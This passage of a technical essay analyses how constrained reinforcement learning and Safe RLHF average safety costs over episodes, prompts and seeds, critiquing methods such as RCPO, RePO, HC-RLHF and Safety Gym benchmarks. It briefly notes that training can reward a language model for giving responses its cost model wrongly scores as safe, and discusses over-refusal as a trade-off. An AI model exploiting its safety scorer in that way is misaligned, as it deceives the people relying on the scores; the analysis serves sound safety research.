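Three of the six RCPO policies ended slightly above the limit, and Tessler and colleagues accurately describe the results as "feasible (or near feasible)". Oddly, in Walker2d the agent without a penalty was already within the limit and earned a reward of 3,364, against 592 with RCPO. The limit was meant to make the motors last longer, so constraining an average is appropriate.

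The theorem doesn't cover these runs, both because they stopped after a million samples and because their learning rate for the weight shrank too quickly. The rate, chosen to avoid oscillations, started at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and was multiplied by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each step. The theorem requires the rates to have an infinite sum, but these add up to at most 500 however long training lasts. Over a million samples, the rate would fall by no more than 0.1%, so it was practically constant.

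### The limit, the average and the last policy

A theorem about a Lagrangian method may call any of three policies safe:

- **The limit policy** is the one that learning approaches if it converges. RCPO's theorem is about this policy. It gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't tell a user how close the agent is when training stops.
- **The mixture policy** picks one of all the policies so far at random and uses it for an episode. Its expected cost is the average of their expected costs.
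- **The last policy** is the one in memory when training stops, and it is usually the one that people deploy.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) states that the standard primal-dual method guarantees convergence only for the mixture of policies. The individual policies can circle the best solution without ever reaching it.

After many cycles in the two-route example, the mixture takes the fast route in one episode out of forty. This makes it policy B, which meets the limit of 25. But the last policy always takes the same route, either the slow one or the fast one. If training stops right after the switch to the fast route, the deployed agent has 1,000 unsafe steps in every episode, even though the guarantee for the average still holds.

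Deploying the mixture would mean storing every network and drawing a new one for each episode. If the owner drew one network and kept it, the robot would have a one-in-forty chance of being permanently unsafe. Averaging the networks' parameters isn't a substitute, because the cost of the averaged network can be quite different from the average of their costs. Bai and colleagues could return an averaged solution because they worked with a table of visit frequencies, and cost is linear in those frequencies. With neural networks, the practical option is to test the last policy on new episodes before using it. A good result would be evidence about that policy, but the theorem about the mixture doesn't guarantee one.

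### When safe episodes pay for unsafe ones

The same averaging affects how researchers measure safety during learning. Let V_k be the expected cost of the policy in episode k, and τ the limit. A common measure of cumulative violation over K episodes is

(Σ_k (V_k − τ))₊,

where (x)₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Because the sum comes first, an episode below the limit pays for one above it. For the alternating policies from the first section, with expected costs of 0 and 50 and a limit of 25, the total is zero after any even number of episodes. Adding up only the excesses gives 12,500 after 1,000 episodes.

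A third measure uses C_k, the cost that the agent actually incurs in episode k. The table compares all three over 1,000 episodes, assuming that the alternating policies incur exactly their expected costs:

| Measure | Expected costs alternate between 0 and 50 | Policy B in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Net total, (Σ(V_k − τ))₊ | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of expected excesses, Σ(V_k − τ)₊ | 12,500 | 0 |
| Sum of actual excesses, Σ(C_k − τ)₊ | 12,500 | 24,375 on average |

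Müller and colleagues credit *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) with pointing out this cancellation. By their account, the 2020 paper analysed both linear programming and Lagrangian algorithms. For linear programming, the sum of excesses grows only in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. The paper bounded only the net total for the Lagrangian algorithms, and left open whether a Lagrangian algorithm could do better.

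Liu and colleagues, who proposed OptPess-LP, also designed OptPess-PrimalDual, a Lagrangian algorithm for users who don't know a strictly safe policy but know that one exists with an expected cost of c⁰. In episode k, the algorithm aims for an expected cost of τ − ε_k instead of τ, where the margin ε_k shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. The margin makes the weight on cost grow faster.

Liu and colleagues promise "bounded constraint violation with arbitrarily high probability" in their abstract. They mean that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the net total stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of episodes. Such a bound allows violations to continue forever, as they do under the alternating policies, whose net total is also bounded. The proof relies on the same kind of cancellation. They choose the margins so that their sum offsets the terms that would otherwise grow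 with K.

The constant can also be enormous. The proof treats the early episodes separately, until ε_k has fallen to half the gap between the safe policy's cost and the limit. In the small example from the discussion of OptPess-LP, with ten steps per episode and a limit of 3, that takes about 2.2 billion episodes. The bound allows each of them to have the highest possible cost of 10, for a total excess of more than 15 billion. The algorithm would probably do far better than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that OptPess-PrimalDual "violates constraints during initial episodes".

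*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) reports "zero constraint violation" for two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, but its definition of violation lets steps below the limit cancel steps above it. The violation after T steps is (Σ c(sₜ, aₜ))₊, where costs range from −1 to 1 and a negative cost means that the agent is below the limit. A thousand steps at +1 followed by a thousand at −1 therefore give a violation of zero. The definition is stricter than the net total above in one respect, because it uses the costs of the steps that the agent actually takes. Like the 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, the monograph acknowledges violations early in learning. Its main example is a limit on a wireless sensor's average power, for which such cancellation is harmless.

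### Counting only the excess

Müller and colleagues answered the open question for environments with finitely many states and actions. They call the sum of expected excesses the strong regret and the net total the weak regret, where regret is the usual term for accumulated shortfall. Their algorithm changes both steps of the Lagrangian method. The policy earns a bonus for randomness, and the new weight is

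λ(1 − ηρ) + η(V_k − τ),

kept between zero and a maximum, with ρ a small positive number. The factor 1 − ηρ makes the weight gradually forget past errors.

Together these changes damp the oscillations. With a bonus for randomness, the agent in the two-route example would no longer jump from one route to the other at λ = 0.1. Its probability of taking the fast route would fall smoothly as the weight rose, so the weight could settle where that probability is close to 1/40. The changes also introduce a small error, because the weight stops moving when V_k − τ = ρλ, which leaves V_k slightly above the limit τ. Müller and colleagues therefore use a smaller ρ when they plan more episodes.

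Müller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strong regret is at most a constant times K^0.93. The average excess per episode therefore goes to zero, but very slowly. Cutting this bound on the average to a tenth would take about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes, whereas a bound proportional to √K would require only 100 times as many. If the algorithm knows the environment exactly, its last policy also converges, coming within ε of the best reward and of every limit after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, so halving ε takes about a thousand times as many updates. In 2024, they expected that a better analysis could improve the rate for strong regret, but left open how close it could get to √K.

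Vignola and colleagues include this algorithm among those that are safe only at convergence. This classification is a little harsh, because the theorem also bounds how many episodes can exceed the limit by a given amount, and their share of all episodes shrinks to zero. Müller and colleagues don't claim safety in every episode. They argue that an agent with no prior knowledge cannot avoid all violations, since it has to try an action at least once to learn that the action is unsafe.

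Müller and colleagues compared their algorithm with the standard one on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made reward and safety conflict, because otherwise the constraint would be easy to meet and no oscillation would occur. The standard algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout, while the new algorithm's oscillations died down. However, the standard algorithm did better on weak regret, so the ranking depended on whether safe episodes could offset unsafe ones. The results are averages over five runs. They chose the settings by experiment, because the theorem's settings would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

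A higher learning rate made the standard algorithm oscillate faster but didn't make the swings smaller. Stooke and colleagues had found that it also made them smaller. The results may differ because Stooke and colleagues raised only the weight's learning rate, whereas the method Müller and colleagues describe uses the same rate for the weight and the policy.

Müller and colleagues illustrate the problem with cancellation using a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next. Under strong regret, one policy's caution cannot offset another's violations. But a policy's safe trajectories can still offset its own crashes, which is why policy B has a strong regret of zero in the table above.

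Other papers call the sum of excesses the "hard" violation, which sounds even more like a condition on each drive. But V_k is usually still an expected value, as in the 2026 paper on stochastic hard constraints from the discussion of zero violation. To count the drives that exceed the limit, researchers have to replace V_k with the realised cost C_k.

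## Averages over starting states: harmlessness limits in Safe RLHF

The expected cost V_k also averages over starting states. If v(s) is the expected cost of an episode that starts in state s, and μ(s) is the probability of starting there, then

J_C(π) = Σₛ μ(s)·v(s).

A policy can therefore meet its limit and still be dangerous from some starting states, as with the robot in the first section that always started from the bad position. Ma and colleagues impose their constraint at every possible starting state, and in earlier work they limited v(s) for each state separately. Such a limit stops one starting state from making up for another, but v(s) is still an average over everything that can happen after the start.

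The environment usually determines a robot's starting state, but a chatbot's starting state is the prompt, which the user chooses deliberately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible under a limit on its expected harmfulness, averaged over prompts. Someone who keeps asking about one topic sees only the responses on that topic, which may be harmful even if the average harmfulness across all users is low.

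### Separate scores for help and harm

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and a trajectory is a prompt with its complete response.

Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

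Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when someone asks how to commit a crime, and a single ranking mixes the two. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators rank responses separately on each. The annotators also labelled every response as safe or harmful, based on 14 categories of harm such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. Dai and colleagues used these data to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm.

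The cost model's training treats 1/(1 + e^(−C)) as the probability that a response with cost C is harmful. A cost of 0 therefore means a 50% probability of harm, a cost of 2 means 88%, and a cost of −2 means 12%.

Dai and colleagues first write down the strictest version of their goal, which is to maximise the expected reward subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model might give. They then explain that reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, and replace it with

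E[C(y, x)] ≤ −d,

where the average is over the training prompts and the model's responses. They openly call this a surrogate. But a reader who stops at the first formula will think that the limit applies to every response.

Safe RLHF introduces d, which sets the limit on average cost, to "exert control over the probability of generating harmful responses", but this control is loose. Suppose the lowest cost the model can reach is −15 and the limit is −3. If 20% of responses cost −15 and the other 80% cost almost exactly zero, the average is about −3, so nearly 80% of responses could cost slightly more than zero and count as harmful. Lowering the limit probably reduces the share of harmful responses in practice, but it doesn't set a useful maximum on that share.

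### Nine safe responses and one harmful one

Suppose a model gives one fixed response to each of ten equally common prompts. Nine of the responses have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of +15. The average cost is (9 × (−2) + 15)/10 = −0.3, which meets a limit of zero even though the tenth prompt always gets a harmful response.

A limit of −3 would rule out this model, but it would allow one whose nine safe responses each have a cost of −5, because that model's average is exactly −3. A large drop in cost can also reflect an improvement that hardly matters. Lowering a response's cost from −5 to −15 reduces its modelled probability of harm from 0.7% to 0.00003%. Few users would notice, but the ten-point drop is enough to offset another response with a cost of 10, which is almost certainly harmful.

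Training uses a Lagrangian version of PPO with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The weight λ on harm rises or falls with a moving average of the costs of recent responses, and all prompts share the same λ. In the ten-prompt example, the average is below zero, so λ falls even though the tenth response is still harmful. Each update still penalises that response, but less and less. Dai and colleagues want λ to fall when the average is low because a model that keeps reducing harm regardless of helpfulness may stop answering reasonable questions.

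### From 53% harmful responses to 2.45%

In 2023, Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, through three rounds of this training. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful responses and added the prompts that worked to the training data.

The researchers tested the models on prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets and a tenth of their own attacks. Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but 2.45% of the final model's. In pairwise comparisons, people and GPT-4 both rated the final model more helpful and more harmless than Alpaca-7B. Its harmlessness score from the human judges was 238 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

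The drop to 2.45% is better evidence about single responses than any average cost, because harmless responses can't cancel out harmful ones in a count. Still, about one in 41 test responses was harmful. Many of the test prompts were deliberately risky, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer harmful responses, while someone searching for weak points could have found more. The training constraint doesn't limit this percentage for any group of users.

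Using human judges also avoided the cost model's mistakes. On test data from the three rounds, the cost model classified 95.62%, 84.54% and 85.88% of responses correctly as safe or harmful. When it had to pick the more harmful of two responses, its choice matched the annotators' choice about 75% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another on harmlessness only 66.53% of the time. So even a language model that kept C at or below zero in every response could give harmful ones. Training may make this worse, because it rewards the language model for finding responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

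### Penalising each harmful response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, named the problem in the ten-prompt example "safety compensation". They call a model "expected safe" if its average cost is at most zero, and "critically safe" if every response it gives to the prompts in a dataset has a cost of at most zero. Their method, RePO, maximises

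E[R(x, y)] − λ·E[max(0, C(x, y))] − β·KL,

where the last term keeps the model close to its starting point. The only change from Safe RLHF's objective is that max(0, C) replaces C. In the ten-prompt example, the nine safe responses now count as zero, so the average penalty is 15/10 = 1.5 instead of −0.3. Because this penalty is never negative, an average of zero would rule out harmful responses.

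The weight λ also differs in that it never falls. After each batch, it rises in proportion to the average of max(0, C). For responses that are already safe, the algorithm optimizes only helpfulness.

Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to requiring C ≤ 0 for every response, but the proof lets λ grow without limit. In their experiments, they capped λ at 15 for one model and 80 for another. With a cap, a harmful response can still be favored if its reward outweighs the penalty.

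A more basic obstacle is that a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it could produce any harmful text that fits within the length limit. No such model can be critically safe unless its developers block unlikely tokens. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that finding a critically safe model may be impossible, and in their abstract they claim better safety only for "nearly all prompts".

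They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which also limits the average cost, on Alpaca-7B and the smaller, newer Llama3.2-3B. The table gives the average cost and the share of responses with a cost of at most zero, both measured with Safe RLHF's cost model. The last column gives the share that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged safe in a separate test.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Cost at most 0 | Safe according to GPT-4o |
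|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

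After Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B's responses had an average cost of −6.92, well below the limit of zero, but 23% of them had a positive cost. RePO reduced that share to under 9%. The reward model rated RePO's responses as slightly more helpful than those of the starting models, and rated Safe RLHF's responses as slightly less helpful.

In another experiment, Peng and colleagues chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. At the end of training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses still had a positive cost with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO.

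Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to max(0, C) because it is the main difference between the two algorithms, but other differences may have contributed. For Alpaca-7B, they used the model that Dai and colleagues had released after their first round, and for Llama3.2-3B they trained the two methods with different learning rates. They also tested only a limit of zero for Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, and a stricter average limit might have narrowed the gap.

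### What RePO still averages

RePO's penalty is an average over sampled responses. A response the model gives once in 1,000 attempts will rarely appear in training, and if its cost is 10, it adds only 0.01 to the average penalty. The penalty also depends on how common each prompt is, so a harmful response to a rare prompt adds little, and one to a prompt outside the dataset adds nothing.

The cost is still the output of a learned model. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train RePO and to calculate the 96.08% in the table, so this test can't reveal errors in the cost model that the language model learned to exploit. GPT-4o gave a much lower figure, 72.03%, but it judged responses to different prompts, including instructions meant to elicit hate speech or other malicious content. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from those errors.

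### High confidence in an average over prompts

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model will meet even its average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) provide such a guarantee in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model with a safety margin and then tests it on held-out prompts. It returns the model if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

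Chittepu and colleagues write in the abstract that the probability of the algorithm returning an "unsafe solution" is no greater than the user's chosen δ. An unsafe solution is a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit, so the guarantee is the same kind as OptPess-LP's. The proof assumes that the average cost in the test is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They warn that the second assumption can fail when people rephrase their requests to evade detection.

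The model from the ten-prompt example would pass this test. Its costs have a standard deviation of 5.1, so with δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, the number in one of the HC-RLHF experiments, the upper bound would be around −0.2. The algorithm would return the model about 99% of the time. This would be correct because the expected cost is below zero, but one prompt in ten would still get a harmful response.

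In 30 trials with a small language model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. This fits the theorem, since 30 trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%.

HC-RLHF also changes what a cost of zero means. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, without the safe-or-harmful labels that Dai and colleagues had added. Comparisons determine only the difference between two costs. The model would fit the data equally well if 5 were added to the cost of every response to a given prompt, so this training doesn't tie zero to the border between safe and harmful. The guarantee about the average of C still holds, but it is less closely connected to actual harm.

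Later summaries tend to omit that the constraint applies to an average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF as replacing the expectation constraint with a high-confidence guarantee, which wrongly suggests that the guarantee no longer involves an expectation. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same words in its background section, but its list of contributions refers accurately to "high-confidence expected-cost constraints". Yaswanth Chittepu is the first author of both this paper and the HC-RLHF paper, so the looser wording is clearly shorthand. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) similarly describes the policies in *Safe RLHF* as "constrained to avoid unsafe behavior" just before giving the correct formula with the expectation.

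### Looking at the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* proposes a method called RAD, which compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The goal is stochastic dominance, meaning that the new model exceeds any given cost level no more often than the reference model does. Under this criterion, a lower average cost can't make up for more frequent high costs.

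The constraint in RAD's training is weaker than this goal. It sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares them position by position, and adds up the improvements. Positions where the new model is worse count as zero. Suppose the reference model gives nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 5, and the new model gives nine with −8 and one with 15. The total improvement is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, with no deduction for the worse tenth response. The paper accordingly says that the constraint "encourages" dominance. The constraint can also give extra weight to improvements in the highest costs.

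In tests, RAD's responses were about as helpful as Safe RLHF's, and they were more harmless, including on prompts unlike those in training. But even a model that achieved full dominance could become more harmful on particular prompts, because RAD pools the costs of all prompts before comparing them.

Other researchers train on the average over only the worst few per cent of outcomes. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) states that this "ensures the model avoids catastrophic failures even if they are statistically rare". This claim is too strong, because the average of the worst 5% can also be acceptable even if a few of those responses are catastrophic.

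### The case for an average limit

Average limits are popular partly because standard algorithms can handle them, as the first section explained. A limit on every response would require searching an enormous number of texts, and the algorithm can score a text for harm only after generating it. Peng and colleagues add that the usual theory of Lagrangian methods requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin, which may not exist when the limit applies to every response.

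An average limit can also prevent needless refusals. A chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but useless. When Dai and colleagues replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed weight of 5, 10 or 100, the model became more harmless but less helpful. Errors in the cost model are another reason to prefer an average limit. If the cost model wrongly gives a tenth of good medical answers a positive cost, a strict limit on every response forces the language model to change or withhold all of those answers, whereas an average limit lets other responses offset the error.

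However, the same tolerance applies when the cost model is right. Peng and colleagues also argue that compensation causes overcaution, because very guarded responses to some prompts offset unsafe responses to others. RePO's helpfulness scores suggest that a penalty on each response needn't make a model less useful. But most prompts in the GPT-4o test were unsafe or controversial, so the test gives little information about how often RePO refuses ordinary questions.

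Developers can also keep an average limit in training and check each response before the user sees it. Dai and colleagues recommend checks before and after the model responds. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes one such check, which draws new responses to a prompt until one has an automatic harm score below a threshold. The method uses calibration data to set the threshold so that it controls a measure of tail risk. *MultiRisk* (2025) handles several risks at once, and its experiments include the version of Alpaca-7B that Dai and colleagues started from.

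These checks act on individual responses, but they also depend on automatic scores and take longer on difficult prompts. The system needs an average of two attempts if half of the responses to a prompt pass, and 100 if only 1% pass.

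## Averages over seeds and episodes: Safety Gym and zero-violation benchmarks

A robot's average cost depends on the mix of places where it works. Ray and colleagues designed the Safety Gym tasks so that the goal, the hazards and the other objects start every episode in new random positions. This stops an agent from memorising one safe route, but it also makes a policy's average cost an average over layouts, some of which may be much more dangerous than others.

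Benchmark tables then average over training runs, and often over tasks too, so it can be hard to tell from a published cost what happened in any single episode.

### What one table entry contains

In Safety Gym, an episode's cost is the number of its 1,000 steps that are unsafe. A step is unsafe if, for example, the robot enters a hazard zone or touches a fragile vase. J_C is the average cost over a batch of episodes, and it estimates the current policy's expected cost. A batch contains 30 episodes for the two simpler robots and 60 for the four-legged Doggo.

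The violation scores in the earlier comparison with CPO come from a formula that Ray and colleagues apply to each training run:

max(0, J_C − 25) / (J_PPO − 25),

where 25 is the limit and J_PPO is the final average cost of ordinary PPO in the same environment. They average the result over three seeds and up to 18 environments. If each final cost comes from a single batch, one figure for all 18 environments condenses 54 training runs and 2,160 episodes.

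The cut-off at zero comes after the averaging over episodes but before the averaging over seeds, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones within a training run, but a safe run can't offset an unsafe one. Dividing by PPO's excess also gives less weight to violations in environments where PPO exceeds the limit by more. An excess of 10 unsafe steps counts as 0.4 where PPO exceeds the limit by 25, but only as 0.04 where PPO exceeds it by 250.

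The final cost leaves out accidents during learning, so Ray and colleagues also report the cost rate, the number of unsafe steps in training divided by the total number of steps. A rate of 0.025 corresponds to the limit of 25 per episode. Suppose a run of 10,000 episodes has 100 unsafe steps in each of the first 1,000 episodes and 10 in each of the others. The average is 19 per episode, a rate of 0.019, so the run passes even though 1,000 episodes had four times the permitted cost. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long run can "average away" early trouble and that the rate doesn't reveal large swings in cost. They still prefer it to counting excesses over the limit, because every unsafe step adds to the harm whether or not the total is over the limit.

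*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023) extended these tasks and tested 16 algorithms on them. Its tables give the average cost divided by the limit, so a value of 1 is exactly at the limit and anything lower counts as compliance. No cut-off applies to individual runs, so a safe run can offset an unsafe one.

Sometimes a paper's text summarizes results by averaging over tasks as well. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on the velocity tasks, in which a robot has to run without going too fast. But in their table for single robots, three of the eight constrained algorithms exceed the limit in at least one of the six velocity tasks. With the humanoid robot, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost is 2.38 times the limit, or about 60 against a limit of 25. The statement is true only of averages over all six tasks, where TRPO-Lagrangian's cost is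 0.98 times the limit.

Another of their tables compares different implementations of the same algorithm, with about three seeds each. On the PointGoal1 task, PPO-Lagrangian scores 1.50 with Ji and colleagues' code and 0.77 with OpenAI's earlier code, so it fails with the first and passes with the second. The table has no measure of spread, so a reader can't tell whether the code or the choice of seeds made the difference.

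### Five training runs with a mean of 20

Suppose an experimenter trains an agent with five seeds under a limit of 25, and the five policies have average costs of 5, 10, 10, 15 and 60. The mean is 20, which would appear in a Safety-Gymnasium table as 0.80 and count as compliance. Yet the fifth policy has more than twice the permitted average cost. Other summaries of the same five runs give quite different impressions:

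| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 20 |
| Median | 10 |
| Interquartile mean | about 12 |
| Mean ± standard error | 20 ± 10 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 20 ± 23 |
| Average excess over 25, cut off at zero for each run | 7 |
| Highest cost | 60 |
| Runs over the limit | 1 of 5 |

Many researchers follow *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) in reporting the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, with a confidence interval. This works well for comparing rewards because one extreme run can't distort it. But it also discards extreme runs, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

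Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn against treating a standard error or a confidence interval as a measure of spread. Both measure uncertainty about the mean and shrink as the number of runs grows. With 500 runs in the same proportions as the five above, the standard error would be about 0.9, but a fifth of the policies would still have a cost of 60.

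The 2021 paper also proposed a more informative option, the performance profile, which plots the whole distribution of results. In a profile of costs, a reader could look up the share of runs with a cost above 25. Tanaka and Mahmood find profiles laborious for large experiments, since every combination of algorithm and task needs its own curve.

### A cost function evolved for zero violations

Some researchers, including Wagner and colleagues, set the limit to zero instead of 25, but zero is hard to reach. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian reduced the average cost in Safety Gym to 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but that neither reached zero when the limit was zero.

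He and colleagues first tried limits below zero. With a limit of −0.1, CPO came close to zero violations, and with −1.0 it reached zero, but its reward fell sharply. They explain that a negative limit makes CPO optimize only for the constraint. No policy can have a negative cost, so CPO in effect never leaves its recovery step. The limit of −0.1 may have left some violations because CPO's linear approximation can predict a cost slightly below zero, which would let it optimize for reward again. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a limit of zero.

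They then changed the cost function. AutoCost adds a second cost to the original one and uses an evolutionary search to design it. A neural network with 41 parameters computes the added cost, which is never negative, from the robot's hazard sensors. The search starts with 50 random networks. For each network, He and colleagues trained one agent with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian, and measured the average original cost of the two final policies. They kept the best five networks, made copies with noisy or rescaled parameters, and repeated the process. Once more than a tenth of the networks led to zero violations, they chose among those by reward.

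The winning network penalizes the robot for being close to a hazard, so it acts as a safety margin. A hand-designed margin also produced zero violations when it was wide enough, but the robot earned less reward.

He and colleagues tested the winner with five seeds per environment. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both reached zero violations with the simple point robot, including in three environments that the search had not used, and with a wheeled car. With Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian did. They attribute CPO's failure to its never having learned the task with that robot, with or without the added cost. In the abstract, they omit this exception and write that the converged policies "in all environments achieve zero constraint violation". The claim is also limited to converged policies, since the agents did violate the constraints while learning.

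The plots show the average cost per episode. An average of exactly zero would mean that no episode had a violation, but an average slightly above zero is hard to distinguish from zero on a plot. This is especially true in the hazard tasks, where the cost in AutoCost is the robot's depth inside the hazard instead of 1 per unsafe step. A robot that spends ten steps at a depth of 0.01 adds only 0.1 to the episode's cost.

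The search also favours lucky candidates. With dozens of candidates at each stage, some may record no violations in the final test only because it included no difficult layouts. Results from environments not used in the search are therefore better evidence than results from the original environment.

### What zero observed violations supports

Even an exact zero covers only the episodes that someone ran. If each episode independently has a probability p of containing a violation, the probability of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which this probability is still at least 5%:

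p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 50 clean episodes, an experimenter can therefore rule out violation rates above about 5.8% with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. Policy B from the first section, which violates the constraint in 2.5% of episodes, would complete 50 episodes without a violation 28% of the time. Showing that a robot fails at most once in a million episodes would require about three million clean episodes.

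The calculation also assumes that the test episodes resemble the ones the robot will face at work. Fifty episodes with the same layout provide evidence only about that layout. If the owner tests ten policies and keeps the one with the fewest violations, that policy's record is partly luck, and the owner should test it again on new episodes before calculating a bound.

### Why more episodes can't replace more runs

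A trial in the table above can be either an episode or a whole training run. Fifty episodes without a violation from one trained policy are evidence about that policy. To learn how often the algorithm produces an unsafe policy, an experimenter has to repeat training with new seeds. If none of five runs produces an unsafe policy, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe runs is still about 45%.

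Training runs that differ only in their seed can give very different results. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and another standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), 100 times each on each of 59 simulated control tasks. When the task was to swing up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and all of these failures were more than one standard deviation from the mean. Across both algorithms, only about 32% of the sets of 100 results were compatible with a normal distribution, whose spread a standard deviation describes well.

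Tanaka and Mahmood measured reward, so their results don't show that safety costs vary in the same way. But suppose safety costs do, and 30% of training runs produce a policy that is unsafe in every episode, while the rest produce policies that are never unsafe. An experimenter who trains five policies and tests each for ten episodes has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing 50 clean episodes. Treating these as 50 independent trials gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, although the true rate across training runs is 30%. Testing each policy for 1,000 episodes instead of ten wouldn't help, because the chance that all five policies are safe would still be 17%. Training nine policies instead of five would raise the chance of seeing at least one failure to about 96%.

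Whether seeds or episodes matter more depends on the decision. A company that has trained one policy and will install it in every robot should focus on testing that policy. But when a paper calls an algorithm safe, the claim covers future training runs, so it needs evidence from many seeds.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend measuring spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, divided by the range of possible scores. They also suggest highlighting the learning curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They leave out the extremes so that a single run can't dominate the result. In a safety test with 100 runs, however, the five worst would be especially important. With only five runs, no statistic can detect a type of failure that none of them had.

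### How recent papers report safety

Yang, Teh and colleagues (ICLR 2026) present a careful table in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, but it still leaves much unanswered. They aim for zero violations and describe an obstacle they call the safety paradox. A safer policy has fewer unsafe states to learn from, so its predictions of danger may become less accurate, much as Ma and colleagues suggested. They therefore train a second policy that deliberately violates the constraints in simulation to supply more examples.

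In theory, their constraint requires that the agent never reach an unsafe state. They measure danger as the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, so a distant violation counts for less than an imminent one. In practice, the estimate is almost never exactly zero, and the code accepts any value up to 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.97, a violation certain to happen 76 steps later falls below this threshold. The claim of near-zero violations therefore rests on the experiments.

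Yang and colleagues report the average number of violating steps per episode over the last tenth of training, as a mean and standard deviation over five seeds. These are three of the results for their method:

| Task | Violating steps per episode |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| PointGoal | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| PointPush | 0.44 ± 0.67 |

The mean of 0.00 is rounded, so there could still be one violating step in every 250 episodes. The mean of 0.09 could come from one violating step in 9% of episodes or from nine violating steps in 1% of them. In PointPush, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which suggests that the runs differed considerably. For example, four runs might have averaged about 0.14 violating steps and the fifth about 1.6. Yang and colleagues don't report the highest cost, a quantile or the share of episodes with a violation, any of which would help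 distinguish these cases. Their description of the results as "near-zero constraint violations" is accurate.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the missing per-episode quantity. For a policy π and a starting state s, it is

φ(s) = E[ 1 if the trajectory from s contains any unsafe state, otherwise 0 ],

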